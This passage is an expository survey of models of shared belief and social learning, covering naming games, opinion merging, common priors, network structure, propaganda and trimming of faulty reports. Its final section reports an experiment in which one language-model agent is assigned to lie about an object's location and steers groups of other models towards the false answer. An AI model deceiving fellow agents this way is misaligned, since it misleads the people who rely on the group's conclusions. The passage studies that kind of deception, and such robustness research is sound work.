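Belief merging still requires the agents to mean the same thing by "bulb". The *Metropolis–Hastings naming game*, which Taniguchi, Yoshida and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Communication through Metropolis-Hastings Naming Game with Deep Generative Models*, define in general form, lets two agents develop common names without any at the start. Each agent has a private category for each name, which gives the probability of what it would perceive if the object had that name. They play as follows:

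1. Both agents look at the same object, and each forms its own internal representation of it.
2. The speaker calculates how probable each name is, given its own representation, and draws a name at random with those probabilities.
3. The listener compares the proposed name with the one it currently uses. It accepts the proposal with probability min(1, *P*(*z* | proposed name)/*P*(*z* | current name)), where *z* is the listener's own representation.
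4. After they have gone through all the objects, the listener adjusts its categories to fit the names it now uses.
5. The agents swap roles and repeat.

Suppose an object's name is either "mug" or "bowl", with equal prior probability. The speaker's evidence makes "mug" 75% probable, so the speaker proposes "mug" three times out of four. The listener's evidence is twice as likely for a bowl as for a mug. If the two agents' evidence is independent given the name, the pooled odds are 3 × 1/2, or 3 to 2, in favour of "mug", which is a probability of 60%.

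The game gives the same figure. When the listener's current name is "bowl", it hears "mug" with probability 0.75 and accepts half the time, so it switches with probability 0.375. When its current name is "mug", it hears "bowl" with probability 0.25 and always accepts. In the long run, switches in the two directions must balance, so the listener uses "mug" 60% of the time. If it accepted every proposal, it would use "mug" 75% of the time, which reflects only the speaker's evidence.

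The reason is that the pooled probability of a name splits into two factors:

*P*(name | both representations) ∝ *P*(name | speaker's representation) × *P*(listener's representation | name).

The speaker's random choice supplies the first factor, and the listener's decision supplies the second. This is the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm, a standard way to sample from a distribution that is hard to calculate directly. Neither agent needs to see the other's representation or categories, because the speaker's factor cancels out of the listener's acceptance rule.

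Taniguchi and colleagues' theorem states that the game samples from the joint posterior over names, representations and categories. The proof treats each object's name as one shared variable, but in practice each agent stores and learns from its own copy. The argument is therefore clearest when the categories stay fixed, as in the example. The game also assumes that both agents know they are looking at the same object, which psychologists call joint attention. If one looks at a mug and the other at a plate, the problem of mistaken identity recurs, and each exchange damages their categories.

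The 2022 experiments used images of ten types of handwritten digit and ten types of fruit and vegetable, and one agent saw rotated versions of the other's images. The table shows how well the agents' groups matched the true types, and how often the agents used the same names for the same objects. A perfect score on either measure is 1, and chance would give about 0.

| Method | Digits: match with true types (each agent) | Digits: same names | Fruit: match with true types (each agent) | Fruit: same names |
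|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naming game | 0.78, 0.78 | 0.91 | 0.76, 0.77 | 0.92 |
| Accept every name | 0.68, 0.65 | 0.81 | 0.52, 0.50 | 0.58 |
| No communication | 0.65, 0.68 | 0.04 | 0.64, 0.65 | −0.08 |
| Sampling with access to both agents | 0.81 | – | 0.74 | – |

Agents that accepted every name agreed much more often than agents that never communicated, but they grouped digits no better and fruit worse. A listener must be able to refuse a name for its own evidence to count.

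Taniguchi, Hashimoto and Ishikawa (2026), in *From joint attention to shared symbols*, explain why a name can stand in for some of what two agents see. Looking at the same object, even from different angles, makes their representations statistically dependent. If objects fall into categories, the category accounts for part of this dependence, and a name can convey that part but not the rest. For example, a large mug looks large to both agents, but the word "mug" does not convey its size.

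*Recursive Metropolis-Hastings Naming Game* (Inukai, Taniguchi and colleagues, 2023) extends the naming game to groups of more than two agents, as an approximate form of Bayesian inference. In an experiment with images of ten fruits and vegetables scanned from different camera angles, the game produced better categories and more agreement on names than accepting every proposed name. Central sampling led to more agreement than the game did, but the tests detected no difference in the quality of the categories. The results do not establish that the game converges in general, or that it samples from the full joint posterior with more than two agents.

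### Is language a collective world model?

*Generative Emergent Communication* (Taniguchi, Ueda and colleagues, 2025) proposes that human language develops in a similar way across a whole society. People observe different parts of the world, describe them in words, and accept or reject each other's words. Language would then hold a collective world model that draws on everyone's experience. On this view, large language models encode knowledge about the physical world because they reconstruct the structure of this collective model from text.

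In the mathematical version, a shared message influences every agent's internal representation. Together, the agents reduce the sum of their errors in predicting their own observations, the gap between their representations and those the message predicts, and a penalty on the message itself. This shows how a common language could result from many agents trying to predict what they observe, but not that human language arose that way.

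The evidence so far comes from much smaller settings. *Metropolis-Hastings algorithm in joint-attention naming game* (2023) tested human players, and Taniguchi, Ueda and colleagues report that the acceptance rule predicted the players' behaviour well. They acknowledge that direct evidence for the larger hypothesis is limited, and that nobody knows whether ordinary conversation performs this kind of inference. One reason for doubt is double counting, because people often repeat what they have read and there is no simple way for a language model trained on the copies to separate them from independent evidence.

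Nomura, Aoki and colleagues (2025), in *Decentralized Collective World Model for Emergent Communication and Coordination*, simulated two agents that together move a point around a star-shaped curve. One agent sees the point's horizontal position precisely and its vertical position only roughly, and the other sees the reverse. In the hardest setting, each sees only one coordinate. Each agent controls movement along a diagonal, so its actions change both coordinates.

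Each agent learns a world model that predicts its own observations, and sends messages of two numbers each. Training makes the agents' messages from the same moment more similar and those from different moments less similar. Before acting, each agent compares its own recent messages with the other's and uses whichever set better explains its observations. The agents learn how to move by imitating expert examples.

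Nomura and colleagues compared these agents with a pair that could not communicate and a pair whose messages came from a network with access to both agents' internal states. When both agents could see everything, all three pairs performed about equally well. Otherwise, the pair with shared internal states coordinated best, followed by the communicating pair and then the pair without communication. The benefit of communication grew as the agents saw less.

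The team also stopped the agents from exchanging messages after training. This clearly hurt performance only when each agent saw a single coordinate. In the easier settings, much of the benefit may therefore have come from training together rather than from messages sent during the task.

The communicating agents' messages reflected the point's true position better than the messages of the pair that shared internal states. Nomura and colleagues conclude that keeping the agents' internal states private helps meaningful symbols emerge. But only the communicating pair had the training step that aligned messages from the same moment, so that step could explain the difference. A fairer test would give both pairs the same training step and vary only whether the agents can see each other's internal states.

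## What if the agents interpret evidence differently or wrongly?

In most of the models so far, agents know how likely each observation is in each state of the world. In practice, agents often have to judge how much to trust a source while using it, and they may reach different judgments.

A 1962 theorem by David Blackwell and Lester Dubins gives some grounds for optimism. Two Bayesians who have different priors but watch the same endless stream of data will make increasingly similar predictions about all the data still to come, provided that neither rules out anything the other considers possible.

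*Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022) illustrates this merging of beliefs with a coin of unknown bias. Suppose one agent starts out expecting heads 50% of the time, as if it had seen one head in two flips, and the other expects 80%, as if it had seen eight in ten. After 100 shared flips with 30 heads, they expect 30.4% and 34.5%. After 10,000 flips with 3,000 heads, their expectations differ by less than 0.05 percentage points.

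The condition, called absolute continuity, is that any event with probability zero for one agent also has probability zero for the other. This includes events that depend on the whole infinite sequence. An agent that is certain the coin is fair considers every finite run of flips possible, even a thousand heads in a row, but it gives zero probability to heads coming up 30% of the time in the long run. It will keep predicting 50% however many flips it sees. *Merging and testing opinions* (2014) shows that merging essentially requires absolute continuity.

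### Predicting alike but disagreeing about the state

Agents can make the same predictions and still disagree about what they want to know. Suppose two robots watch a warning light on a machine, and each thinks there is a 50% chance of a fault. The light gives an independent reading every minute. If it is wired correctly, it is on 80% of the time when there is a fault and 20% of the time when there isn't. If the wires are crossed, these figures are reversed. Robot 1 puts the chance of crossed wires at 5%, and robot 2 puts it at 75%.

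When the light comes on, both robots apply Bayes' rule correctly, but their beliefs move in opposite directions. Robot 1 gives the light a probability of 0.95 × 0.8 + 0.05 × 0.2 = 0.77 if there is a fault and 0.23 if there isn't, so it becomes more confident that there is a fault. Robot 2 gives it probabilities of 0.35 and 0.65, so it becomes less confident.

| Probability of a fault | Robot 1 | Robot 2 |
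|---|---|---|
| Before any reading | 50% | 50% |
| After one reading, with the light on | 77% | 35% |
| After a very long run, with the light on 80% of the time | 95% | 25% |

More readings widen the disagreement. A light that is on 80% of the time means either a fault and correct wiring or no fault and crossed wires, and no number of readings can distinguish the two. Each robot's probability of a fault therefore settles at the probability it originally gave to correct wiring. Both robots now expect the light to be on 80% of the time, as Blackwell and Dubins's theorem requires, but their probabilities of a fault differ by 70 percentage points.

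### How little uncertainty it takes

The robots began with very different opinions about the wiring. *Fragility of asymptotic agreement under Bayesian learning* (Acemoglu, Chernozhukov and Yildiz, 2016) shows that two agents can keep disagreeing even when both are almost sure how a source works and almost agree about how it works.

Here is a version of their example with numbers. The state is A or B, and a source keeps reporting one or the other. Agent 1 starts with a probability of 1/3 for A and is 99% sure that the source is right between 69.5% and 70.5% of the time. Agent 2 starts with a probability of 2/3 for A and is 99% sure that the source is right between 71.5% and 72.5% of the time. Each agent assigns the remaining 1% to the possibility that the reports are unrelated to the state and could come in any proportion. Suppose 70% of the reports name A.

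| Reports seen | Agent 1's belief in A | Agent 2's belief in A |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33% | 67% |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 20,000 | over 99.9% | 67% |

After 1,000 reports, a share of 70% could easily be a chance deviation from 72%, so both agents conclude that the state is A. After 20,000 reports, chance no longer plausibly explains the difference, so agent 2 decides that the source is uninformative and returns to its prior. If 72% of the reports had named A, agent 1 would have done this instead. Each agent can foresee this, so each is nearly certain that it will learn the state and that the other will not.

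More evidence of the same kind can weaken a conclusion. Acemoglu and colleagues give the example of inspectors looking for a secret nuclear weapons programme. Radioactive residue at three sites would be damning, but residue at every site in the country would suggest a problem with the measurements.

Acemoglu and colleagues prove that for every model in which agents know how observations relate to the state, there are very similar models in which large disagreements last forever. They also prove that agents in these similar models, like those in the table, can agree closely for a long time first.

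Whether a particular small uncertainty does this depends on its shape. The agents above have expectations with sharp edges, and an agent's trust in the source collapses once the share of reports falls outside them. If each agent's uncertainty instead follows a normal curve around its best guess, the lasting disagreement vanishes as the curve narrows. If the curve has thick tails, so that its height falls only as a power *α* of the distance from the best guess, some disagreement remains. For agents with even priors who think the source is right with probabilities *p*₁ and *p*₂, the remaining gap is approximately

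*x*^(−*α*)/(*x*^(−*α*) + *y*^(−*α*)), where *x* = *p*₁ + *p*₂ − 1 and *y* = |*p*₁ − *p*₂|.

With *α* = 2, agents whose best guesses about the source are 60% and 80% differ by 20 percentage points about the state, but agents whose guesses are 70% and 72% differ by only 0.2 points. In this family, agents who nearly agree about the source also nearly agree about the state.

### When the truth is not among the options

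Unlike the agents so far, a *misspecified* agent gives no probability to the truth about its source. Robert Berk showed in 1966 that such an agent's belief concentrates on whichever of its hypotheses comes closest to the truth, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence.

Suppose a coin lands heads 70% of the time, but an agent considers only 50% and 80% possible. The 80% option is closer to the truth, with a divergence of 0.028 nats compared with 0.082 for 50%. After 100 flips with 70 heads, an agent that started with even odds favours 80% by about 224 to 1, and it eventually becomes certain of it. A second agent that considers only 60% and 90% also becomes certain, but of 60%, from the same flips. If both agents had the same two options, they would agree and both be wrong. If the coin is fair and the options are 40% and 60%, both options are equally far from the truth and the agent's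 belief never settles.

Misinterpreting evidence often does little damage. If a thermometer reads a tenth of a degree too high and an agent believes it is exact, the agent's estimate will end up a tenth of a degree too high. *Misinterpreting Others and the Fragility of Social Learning* (Frick, Iijima and Ishii, 2020) proves a general version for one agent that watches an outside source. If the agent is only slightly wrong about how the observations depend on the state, its final belief is only slightly wrong too.

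### Misreading other agents

Frick and colleagues then show that this reassuring result can fail when agents learn from one another's actions. Their setting is as follows:

- The state is a number in some range, such as the quality of a product.
- Each member of a very large population has a fixed taste and makes one private observation of the state at the start.
- In every round, each agent chooses between two actions, such as recommending the product or not. It then sees what one randomly chosen agent did. Higher quality and a stronger taste for the product both favour recommending it.
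- Agents never see how well their own choices turned out.
- All agents have the same belief about how tastes are distributed, and each takes for granted that everyone shares it.

If the agents' belief about the distribution of tastes is correct, almost everyone learns the true state. But for any distribution of tastes and any state, an arbitrarily small error about the distribution can make almost everyone certain of that state, whether or not it is the true one.

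Frick and colleagues apply their analysis to fake recommendations, among other cases. Suppose a product's quality lies between 0 and 1, and when everyone believes it is *w*, a share 0.2 + 0.6*w* of honest customers recommend the product. Sellers have paid 1% of the population to recommend it regardless, and nobody else knows. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume everyone sees the exact share of people who recommend it in each round.

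Suppose the true quality is 0.3 and everyone starts out believing this. Then 38% of honest customers recommend the product, and paid customers raise the overall share to 38.62%. Customers who think all recommendations are honest infer a quality of 0.310. In the next round, honest customers act on this new belief, which raises the share to 39.23% and the inferred quality to 0.321. After 113 rounds, everyone believes that the product has the highest possible quality, and the same would happen from any other starting belief. In the full model, where agents see one action per round and remember the earlier ones, beliefs change more slowly but end up the same.

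Now suppose honest customers test the product themselves in every round and recommend it according to their own results. The share of recommendations stays at 38.62%, and the belief of an observer who doesn't know about the paid customers stays at 0.310. The error is the same in both cases, but here the recommendations still depend directly on the product's quality. In Frick and colleagues' setting, they depend on it only through what people already believe, so nothing corrects a belief that drifts.

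Agents who slightly underestimate how much tastes vary can all become certain of the same middling quality. More generally, for well-behaved distributions, an error divides the range of states into a limited number of intervals, and agents reach the same conclusion for every state within an interval.

Several changes to the setting limit the harm:

- **Fewer possible states.** If quality can only be 0, 0.5 or 1, a group that believes 0.5 sees 50.5% of customers recommend the product. It expected 50%, but the alternatives predict 20% and 80%, so it keeps the right belief. For any finite set of states, agents learn the truth if their error is small enough, but the permitted error shrinks as the number of states grows.
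- **Fresh evidence.** If agents keep making private observations, small errors have small effects. But if these observations are very weak, beliefs can still end up close to a false state. Aislinn Bohren and Daniel Hauser found that learning withstands small errors when agents act one after another, in a model where new public evidence keeps arriving or some agents act on their private evidence alone.
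- **Some agents who know better.** If part of the population knows the true distribution and exactly how many others are mistaken, these agents learn the state. Their behaviour also keeps the mistaken agents close to the truth. But if they are even slightly wrong about how many are mistaken, the whole population can again become certain of a false state.

### Must rational agents share a prior?

If two agents interpret the same evidence differently, one can describe them as having different priors over how the evidence arises. Aumann's theorem assumes they have the same prior. *Common Knowledge and Disparate Priors* (Hellman, 2007) traces the usual defence of this assumption to John Harsanyi, who held that differences in people's probabilities should come from differences in their information. Aumann argued similarly that rational agents with the same information should have the same beliefs.

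Critics reply that there was never a moment when everyone had the same information and could have agreed on a prior. People have different experiences from birth and interpret them in different ways. Morris (1995), in *The Common Prior Assumption in Economic Theory*, asks why economists allow people to have their own preferences but not their own probabilities. He also argues that rational people with a common prior could not openly disagree, yet apparently rational people do so all the time. This argument is not decisive, because people may reason badly or lack common knowledge of each other's beliefs.

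Acemoglu and colleagues' results weaken another defence, that shared experience would eventually bring different priors together. After long experience, agents may predict the same reports but still disagree about the state.

Hanson (2006), in *Uncommon Priors Require Origin Disputes*, defends common priors by asking where an agent thinks its prior came from. He imagines an earlier version of each agent that does not yet know which priors it and the others will receive. This version has a *pre-prior*, written *q*ᵢ, which covers both ordinary events and the assignment of priors. Hanson's condition, *pre-rationality*, is that

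*q*ᵢ(*E* | *p*₁, …, *p*ₙ) = *p*ᵢ(*E*)

for every event *E*. That is, an agent's prior should equal what its pre-prior would imply once it learned which priors everyone had received.

Suppose a random draw at the factory gave robot 1 a 5% prior for crossed wires and robot 2 a 75% prior, and the draw could just as easily have gone the other way. If robot 1 is pre-rational, its pre-prior must give crossed wires a 5% chance conditional on its drawing the low prior and a 75% chance conditional on its drawing the high one. But if robot 1 believes the draw had nothing to do with the wiring, these two probabilities must be equal. Robot 1 must therefore either believe that the draw was related to the wiring or give up the idea that its prior can depend on the draw.

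Hanson applies this to two astronomers who have the same data but disagree about whether the universe is infinite. Each must believe that the process that produced their priors made their own prior track the truth better than the other's. Ordinary genetic inheritance gives neither of them a reason to think so. Hanson does not assume that agents share a pre-prior, so they can still disagree, but only if they also disagree about where their priors came from.

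The argument's weak point is its assumption of pre-rationality. An agent might reasonably think that a careless programmer would have given it foolish beliefs, without thinking that those beliefs would then have been likely to be true, and this violates pre-rationality. The argument is most persuasive when agents know that their priors differ by accident and have no reason to trust one accident more than another.

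### What survives without a common prior

Part of Aumann's proof still works. If an agent's probability is common knowledge, it must equal that agent's prior probability given everything that is common knowledge. Any remaining disagreement therefore comes from the agents' different priors rather than from evidence only one of them has seen.

Hellman measures this exactly for two agents. Many priors can produce the same posteriors, so he selects one matched pair. If the expected values of a quantity under these two priors differ by *ε*, and both agents' estimates of it are common knowledge, then the estimates also differ by exactly *ε*. Agents with different priors therefore cannot agree to disagree about a quantity that has the same expected value under both matched priors.

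Bets can reveal conflicting priors. Hellman describes a result that several economists proved independently: agents lack a common prior exactly when some bet exists that each expects to profit from, whatever they privately observe. For example, the robots could each bet a dollar, with robot 1 betting on a fault if the light comes on and on no fault if it stays off. Whether or not the light comes on, robot 1 expects to gain 54 cents and robot 2 expects to gain 30. These expectations cannot both be right, because one robot's gain is the other's loss.

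Conversation calibration also leads to agreement without a common prior, because it tests predictions against outcomes. For this, the robots with the light would need to find out, at least sometimes, whether the machine had a fault.

### What agents can do

Agents that disagree about a source can start by exchanging reasons. Robot 1 may have seen a technician test the light, in which case its 5% is based on evidence that robot 2 can use. If neither robot has such a reason, Hanson's argument suggests that neither should keep its number.

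Exchanging interpretations of the evidence is riskier. Rodríguez Farrés and Cerquides (2026), in *Contagious Misinterpretations*, study agents who apply the multiplying rule to their neighbours' interpretations as well as to their beliefs. An interpretation here is the probability an agent assigns to each observation under each hypothesis. The agents converge on a common interpretation, which depends most on whoever has the most influence over interpretations. Their beliefs then concentrate on the hypothesis that best fits everyone's observations under that interpretation.

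Rodríguez Farrés and Cerquides use vaccination as their running example. Suppose 80% of people are vaccinated but make up only half of severe cases, so the vaccine clearly protects. If the vaccine did nothing, everyone would expect vaccinated people to make up 80% of severe cases. If it works, moderate people expect that share to be 50%, but strict people expect only 5%. When people exchange only beliefs and the moderates have 80% of the influence, everyone becomes certain that the vaccine works.

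If people also exchange interpretations, and the strict have 80% of the influence over them, the shared expectation for a working vaccine falls to about 9%. The true figure of 50% fits that worse than it fits the 80% expected from a useless vaccine, so everyone, including the moderates, becomes certain that the vaccine does nothing. If the two groups' influence is swapped, everyone, including the strict, correctly becomes certain that it works. Agents in this model never check their interpretations against data, so nothing favours the more accurate one.

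To settle their dispute about the wiring, the robots need readings from machines whose condition they already know. More readings from the original machine won't help. If the light is right in eight of ten tests on the known machines, robot 2's probability that the wiring is correct rises from 25% to 99.9%, and the robots then agree about the original machine.

An agent can also check whether all the hypotheses it considers are wrong. The agent that became certain of 80% heads would see about 700 heads in 1,000 flips, roughly eight standard deviations below the 800 it expects. This check can fail when the only data are other agents' actions. In most of Frick and colleagues' cases, the false belief eventually predicts those actions perfectly, so only new evidence about the state itself would reveal the error.

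An agent can keep a record of another agent's errors and use it to interpret later reports. Suppose a partner has reported a fault in 60 of 100 faulty machines and 20 of 100 sound ones. The partner's next report of a fault is evidence for a fault with a likelihood ratio of about 3 to 1, whatever its reasons for making the report. If the two rates were swapped, the same report would be equally strong evidence that the machine is sound.

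## Can more communication make a group less accurate?

The models so far assume that an agent's beliefs don't affect what it privately observes, but in practice they often do. Doctors learn how well a new treatment works only while some of them prescribe it, and they stop prescribing it once they think the old one is better. In such cases, sharing results can make a group stop collecting evidence too early.

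### Zollman's model

Zollman (2007), in *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities*, studied this problem with a model that the economists Venkatesh Bala and Sanjeev Goyal had introduced in 1998. Agents choose repeatedly between two options. In the usual version, option A is familiar and succeeds 50% of the time. Option B is new, and the agents know only that its success rate is either slightly above or slightly below 50%. In fact it is above. Each round has three steps:

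1. Every agent tries the option it currently thinks is better, a fixed number of times.
2. It sees its own results and those of its neighbours.
3. It updates its belief about B by Bayes' rule.

Trying A reveals nothing about B. If all the agents come to prefer A, the evidence stops and they never discover their mistake.

Zollman gives an example with four medical researchers, who put the chance that a new treatment is better at 33%, 49%, 51% and 66%. Only the last two test it. Suppose both get slightly unlucky results, each 1.5 times as likely if the treatment is worse than if it is better. The chance of this is 16%. If everyone sees both results, their estimates fall to 18%, 30%, 32% and 46%, and nobody tests the treatment again. If the fourth researcher had seen only their own result, they would still have put the chance at 56% and run another test, which might have corrected the error.

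All the researchers reasoned soundly from the pooled evidence, and their beliefs differed only because their priors did. Sharing made each researcher's beliefs reflect the existing evidence more accurately, but it also led them to stop looking for more.

Zollman compared a cycle, in which each agent sees two neighbours, with a complete network, in which everyone sees everyone. With ten agents, 1,000 trials per agent per round and a success rate of 50.1% for B, the complete network settled on B in about 89% of simulations and the cycle in about 97%. Zollman also tested every possible network of three to six agents. Among the six-agent networks, the share of possible links that were present predicted failure better than any other common measure. Whether some agents had many more links than others made no difference.

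### How hard must the problem be?

Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor (2017), in *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?*, repeated the simulations with a wider range of settings. The cycle's advantage soon disappeared as the problem got easier. The table shows results for ten agents that each run 1,000 trials per round.

| B's success rate | Chance that 1,000 trials of B give fewer than 500 successes | Advantage of the cycle |
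|---|---|---|
| 50.1% | 46% | About 8 percentage points |
| 51% | 25% | Less than 2 points |
| 52.5% | 5% | None detected |

The advantage also shrinks when agents run more trials per round and when groups are large. With 100 agents and a success rate of 50.1%, the complete network found the better option 99.12% of the time, and the cycle found it 100% of the time. But the complete network took 20 rounds on average, compared with 1,977 for the cycle.

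Rosenstock and colleagues never saw the effect reverse in this model, so Zollman's result holds for hard problems. They doubt that the effect often matters in practice, since nobody knows whether real research communities fall within the narrow range where it is large. The stakes in that range can also be low. If A succeeds 50% of the time and B 50.1%, a group that wrongly settles on A loses one success per 1,000 trials. That loss is still serious if the trials involve millions of patients.

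### Tests on people and AI agents

Laboratory results are mixed. Hofstra, Corten and Buskens (2015) had people choose among options of unknown profitability and found that denser networks led to more profitable choices, the opposite of Zollman's result.

In other experiments, groups search a hidden landscape where each point has a payoff and nearby points tend to have similar payoffs. Zollman (2025) reviews several of these experiments in *Beliefs and Social Networks* and concludes that limiting information can sometimes help by keeping the search diverse. The evidence includes a 2012 experiment by Winter Mason and Duncan Watts. But He, Kuhlman and Deng (2026) reanalysed the data from that experiment in *Collaborative Spatial Learning with Multi-LLM Agents in Networked Social Experiments* and report that groups did better when information had to travel through fewer links.

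He and colleagues then gave the same kind of task to groups of 16 language-model agents, all running gpt-oss-120b. In each of 15 rounds, every agent picked a point on a grid and saw its payoff, along with the past choices and payoffs of three neighbours. Without instructions on where to start, the agents first chose the exact centre of the grid 7,677 times out of 7,680, and the network's shape had no detectable effect. Adding one sentence telling them to choose their first point at random raised the average payoff by 9.4 points out of 100. With this instruction, networks with shorter paths did better, but the gap between the best and worst of the eight networks was under 3 points.

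The lack of diversity at the start therefore did more harm than any choice of network. This was not a direct test of Zollman's model, because payoffs were exact, so no agent could have an unlucky run, and all eight networks had the same number of links. *Artificial collectives of specialists and generalists excel at different tasks* (2026) found that dense ties helped simulated teams on smooth problems and sparse ties helped on rugged ones, but He and colleagues found no such difference between their easy and hard landscapes.

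### Discounting evidence from those who disagree

O'Connor and Weatherall (2017), in *Scientific Polarization*, used the same two options but changed how agents treat each other's results. Everyone reports honestly and sees every report, but an agent trusts a report less if the sender's belief is far from its own. Let *d* be the distance between the two beliefs and *m* the strength of the distrust. If *P*(*E*) is the probability the receiver gave to the evidence *E* before the report, its probability that *E* really occurred becomes

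*P*′(*E*) = 1 − min(1, *md*) × (1 − *P*(*E*)).

The receiver's new belief that B is better is an average of what it would believe if *E* had occurred, weighted by *P*′(*E*), and what it would believe if *E* had not occurred, weighted by 1 − *P*′(*E*). Once *md* reaches 1, the report has no effect.

Suppose B succeeds either 60% or 40% of the time, *m* is 2, and two agents put the chance that B is better at 60% and 20%. The more optimistic agent tries B ten times and gets seven successes, which raises its belief to 88%. The sceptic only partly trusts this report, so its own belief rises to just 27%. Full trust would have raised it to 56%, and the sceptic would have started testing B itself. The gap between the two agents' beliefs is now 61 percentage points, over the limit of 50, so the sceptic ignores the other agent's later reports. Because it prefers A, it also collects no evidence of its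 own about B.

Every simulation without distrust ended in consensus. With distrust, 40% of runs across all the settings O'Connor and Weatherall tried ended with everyone favouring B, 10% with everyone favouring A, and 50% in a permanent split, which includes runs with a single holdout. These shares depend on the settings. A permanent split is impossible if *m* is at most 1, but at *m* = 1 agreement took two to three times as long as without distrust.

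The mechanism resembles bounded confidence, except that these agents exchange evidence rather than opinions. Weatherall and O'Connor (2018) extended the model to several questions at once in *Endogenous Epistemic Factionalization* and found that agents formed factions that disagreed on unrelated topics.

Some distrust is useful if a group contains dishonest members. O'Connor and Weatherall suggest judging a source by whether its results persistently differ from those of most other sources, instead of by whether it shares one's beliefs.

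### One agent that never updates

Under the DeGroot rule, a single agent that never changes its belief *c* eventually brings everyone else to that belief, as long as every other agent listens to it directly or through a chain. Suppose each chain has at most *L* links and every weight along the chains is at least *w* > 0. After *L* rounds, *c* makes up at least a share *w*^*L* of everyone's belief. The rest is an average of what the agents believed *L* rounds earlier, so the greatest distance from *c* shrinks to at most 1 − *w*^*L* of its former size. The same happens every *L* rounds, so the distance approaches zero.

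Adding more honest agents doesn't protect the group. If each honest agent gives the stubborn agent 1% of its weight and spreads the rest evenly among the honest agents, their average distance from the stubborn agent's view halves every 69 rounds, whether there are a thousand of them or a million.

The stubborn agent has much less influence when the others stay partly tied to their first opinions, as in Friedkin and Johnsen's model. If the thousand agents each keep half their weight on their original belief, the stubborn agent's share of their average final belief falls from 100% to about 1%.

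### True but one-sided reports

A source can also mislead without saying anything false. O'Connor and Weatherall give the example of the Tobacco Industry Research Committee. The heads of major tobacco firms created it in 1954, and it selectively shared misleading results about smoking.

Suppose again that B succeeds 60% of the time, and a listener wants to know whether the rate is 60% or 40%. Researchers run studies of ten trials each. By chance, about 17% of the studies have fewer than five successes, and a propagandist passes only those on to the listener.

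A study that the listener sees regardless of its result moves the log-odds 0.81 nats towards the truth on average, while one that the propagandist passes on moves them 1.15 nats away from it. The propagandist has to search about six studies to find one to pass on, so the propagandist's effect is 0.19 nats per study searched. If the listener sees one unselected study per round, the propagandist can outweigh it by searching five others. With 50 trials per study, unfavourable results are much rarer, and the propagandist would have to search 43 studies to outweigh it.

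Tagging each result with its origin does not solve this problem, because every result is genuine and none is a duplicate. Knowing how many studies exist helps more. A listener who knows both that number and the propagandist's rule can treat each withheld study as evidence for B, with a likelihood ratio of about 2.3.

More links can also help, because they bring in results that nobody has selected. Rosenstock and colleagues cite a model by Bennett Holman and Justin Bruner in which a biased agent tries to sway a group, and groups with more links do better.

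### Trimming extreme reports

Agents can limit the damage from faulty neighbours without knowing which ones are faulty. An agent that wants to tolerate up to *F* of them does the following in each round:

1. It discards the *F* highest reports above its own belief, or all of them if there are fewer than *F*.
2. It does the same with the *F* lowest reports below its own belief.
3. It averages the remaining reports with its own belief.

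If a faulty report above the agent's own belief survives, the agent must have discarded *F* reports at least as high. At most *F* − 1 of those came from other faulty neighbours, so at least one came from an honest neighbour. The surviving report therefore lies between the agent's own belief and an honest neighbour's. Faulty agents can still influence the group's final beliefs, but they cannot move them outside the range of the honest agents' starting beliefs.

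An agent needs at least 2*F* + 1 neighbours to be sure that at least one report survives trimming. In a cycle, where each agent has two neighbours, trimming for even one faulty neighbour can leave an agent with only its own belief. Heath LeBlanc and colleagues proved in 2013 that the honest agents reach agreement if the network is dense enough that, for any two non-overlapping sets of agents, at least one set contains an agent with 2*F* + 1 or more neighbours outside that set. Ten fully connected agents meet this condition for *F* = 2.

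If all the reports are honest and their errors are normally distributed, trimming loses little accuracy. Averaging five readings after dropping the highest and lowest is as accurate as averaging 4.4 readings without trimming. Keeping only the middle reading, which protects against two faulty reports, is as accurate as averaging 3.5.

The loss is much greater when only one agent has the crucial evidence. Suppose nine sensors cannot see the broken part of a machine and report a 50% chance of a fault, while a tenth can see it and reports 99%. An agent that discards the highest and lowest reports loses the only useful one. A better formula would not solve this, because the agent may be unable to tell a lone honest witness from a lone liar. If *F* witnesses might lie, and nothing else distinguishes them from the honest ones, it takes at least 2*F* + 1 witnesses to the same fact to guarantee an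 honest majority.

### A liar among language models

Yan, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *When Truth Is Distributed*, tested groups of language models with too few witnesses to meet this standard. In each of 120 stories, an object moves between containers. Five agents each see some of the moves, and exactly two see the last one. The researchers ran each story once with all agents honest and once with one of those two witnesses lying. In one version of the lie, the witness reports the real last move, then falsely adds that the object was moved back to the previous container.

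The agents received each other's testimony, then held three rounds of discussion and voted on where the object was. The table combines results for GPT-5.5, DeepSeek-v4-pro and Grok-4.5. It leaves out the vote of the agent assigned to lie, and a majority means at least three of the other four.

| Result | All honest | One liar |
|---|---|---|
| Majority for the true location | 72.5% | 14.2% |
| Majority for the liar's location | 4.4% | 43.3% |
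| Majority for "unknown", or no majority | 22.5% | 42.2% |

About 85% of the final gap in true majorities appeared before discussion began, when the agents had only read the testimony. Discussion then turned many undecided groups towards the liar's location.

The agents reasoned better than the fall from 72.5% to 14.2% suggests. They knew that at most one of them might be unreliable, but with the lie included, the reports fit two complete histories that end in different places. Yan and colleagues checked this for every story. "Unknown" was therefore the best answer for most of the agents, and their instructions allowed it. The clearer failure is that 43% of the groups settled on the liar's location. The three agents who had not seen the last move endorsed that location in 71% of their statements and the honest witness's in 25%, although the evidence favoured neither.

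Removing the liar before the discussion did little good if it had already testified. With GPT-5.5, the other agents found the true location in 93 of 120 stories when the liar left without testifying, but in only 37 when it gave its false testimony and then left, because honest agents kept repeating the lie.

Adding three observers with no evidence of their own worked better. When the observers only read the discussion and then voted, a majority of them chose the liar's location in 18 runs, compared with 51 for the original participants. Majorities of the two groups chose the true location about equally often. When the observers also joined the discussion, majorities for the liar's location across the whole group fell by 90%. Majorities for the true location fell too, so Yan and colleagues conclude that observers reduce risk without correcting errors. The testimony did not settle the question,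 so moving groups from a false answer to "unknown" was an improvement.

Yan and colleagues recommend that systems distinguish first-hand evidence from repetition. That would help agents avoid counting a repeated lie several times, but it would not expose the lie. Labels in this experiment already separated direct observations from relayed messages, and a liar can claim to have seen something directly. A third agent who watched the object until the end would probably have helped more, since with at most one liar, at least two of the three witnesses would have agreed on the truth.

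### Speed, diversity and robustness

Dense networks are faster than sparse ones and give each agent more reports to check against one another, which makes trimming possible. But they preserve less diversity and can end a search too soon. Trimming may make that worse, since agents may discard reports from someone whose belief is unpopular but correct.

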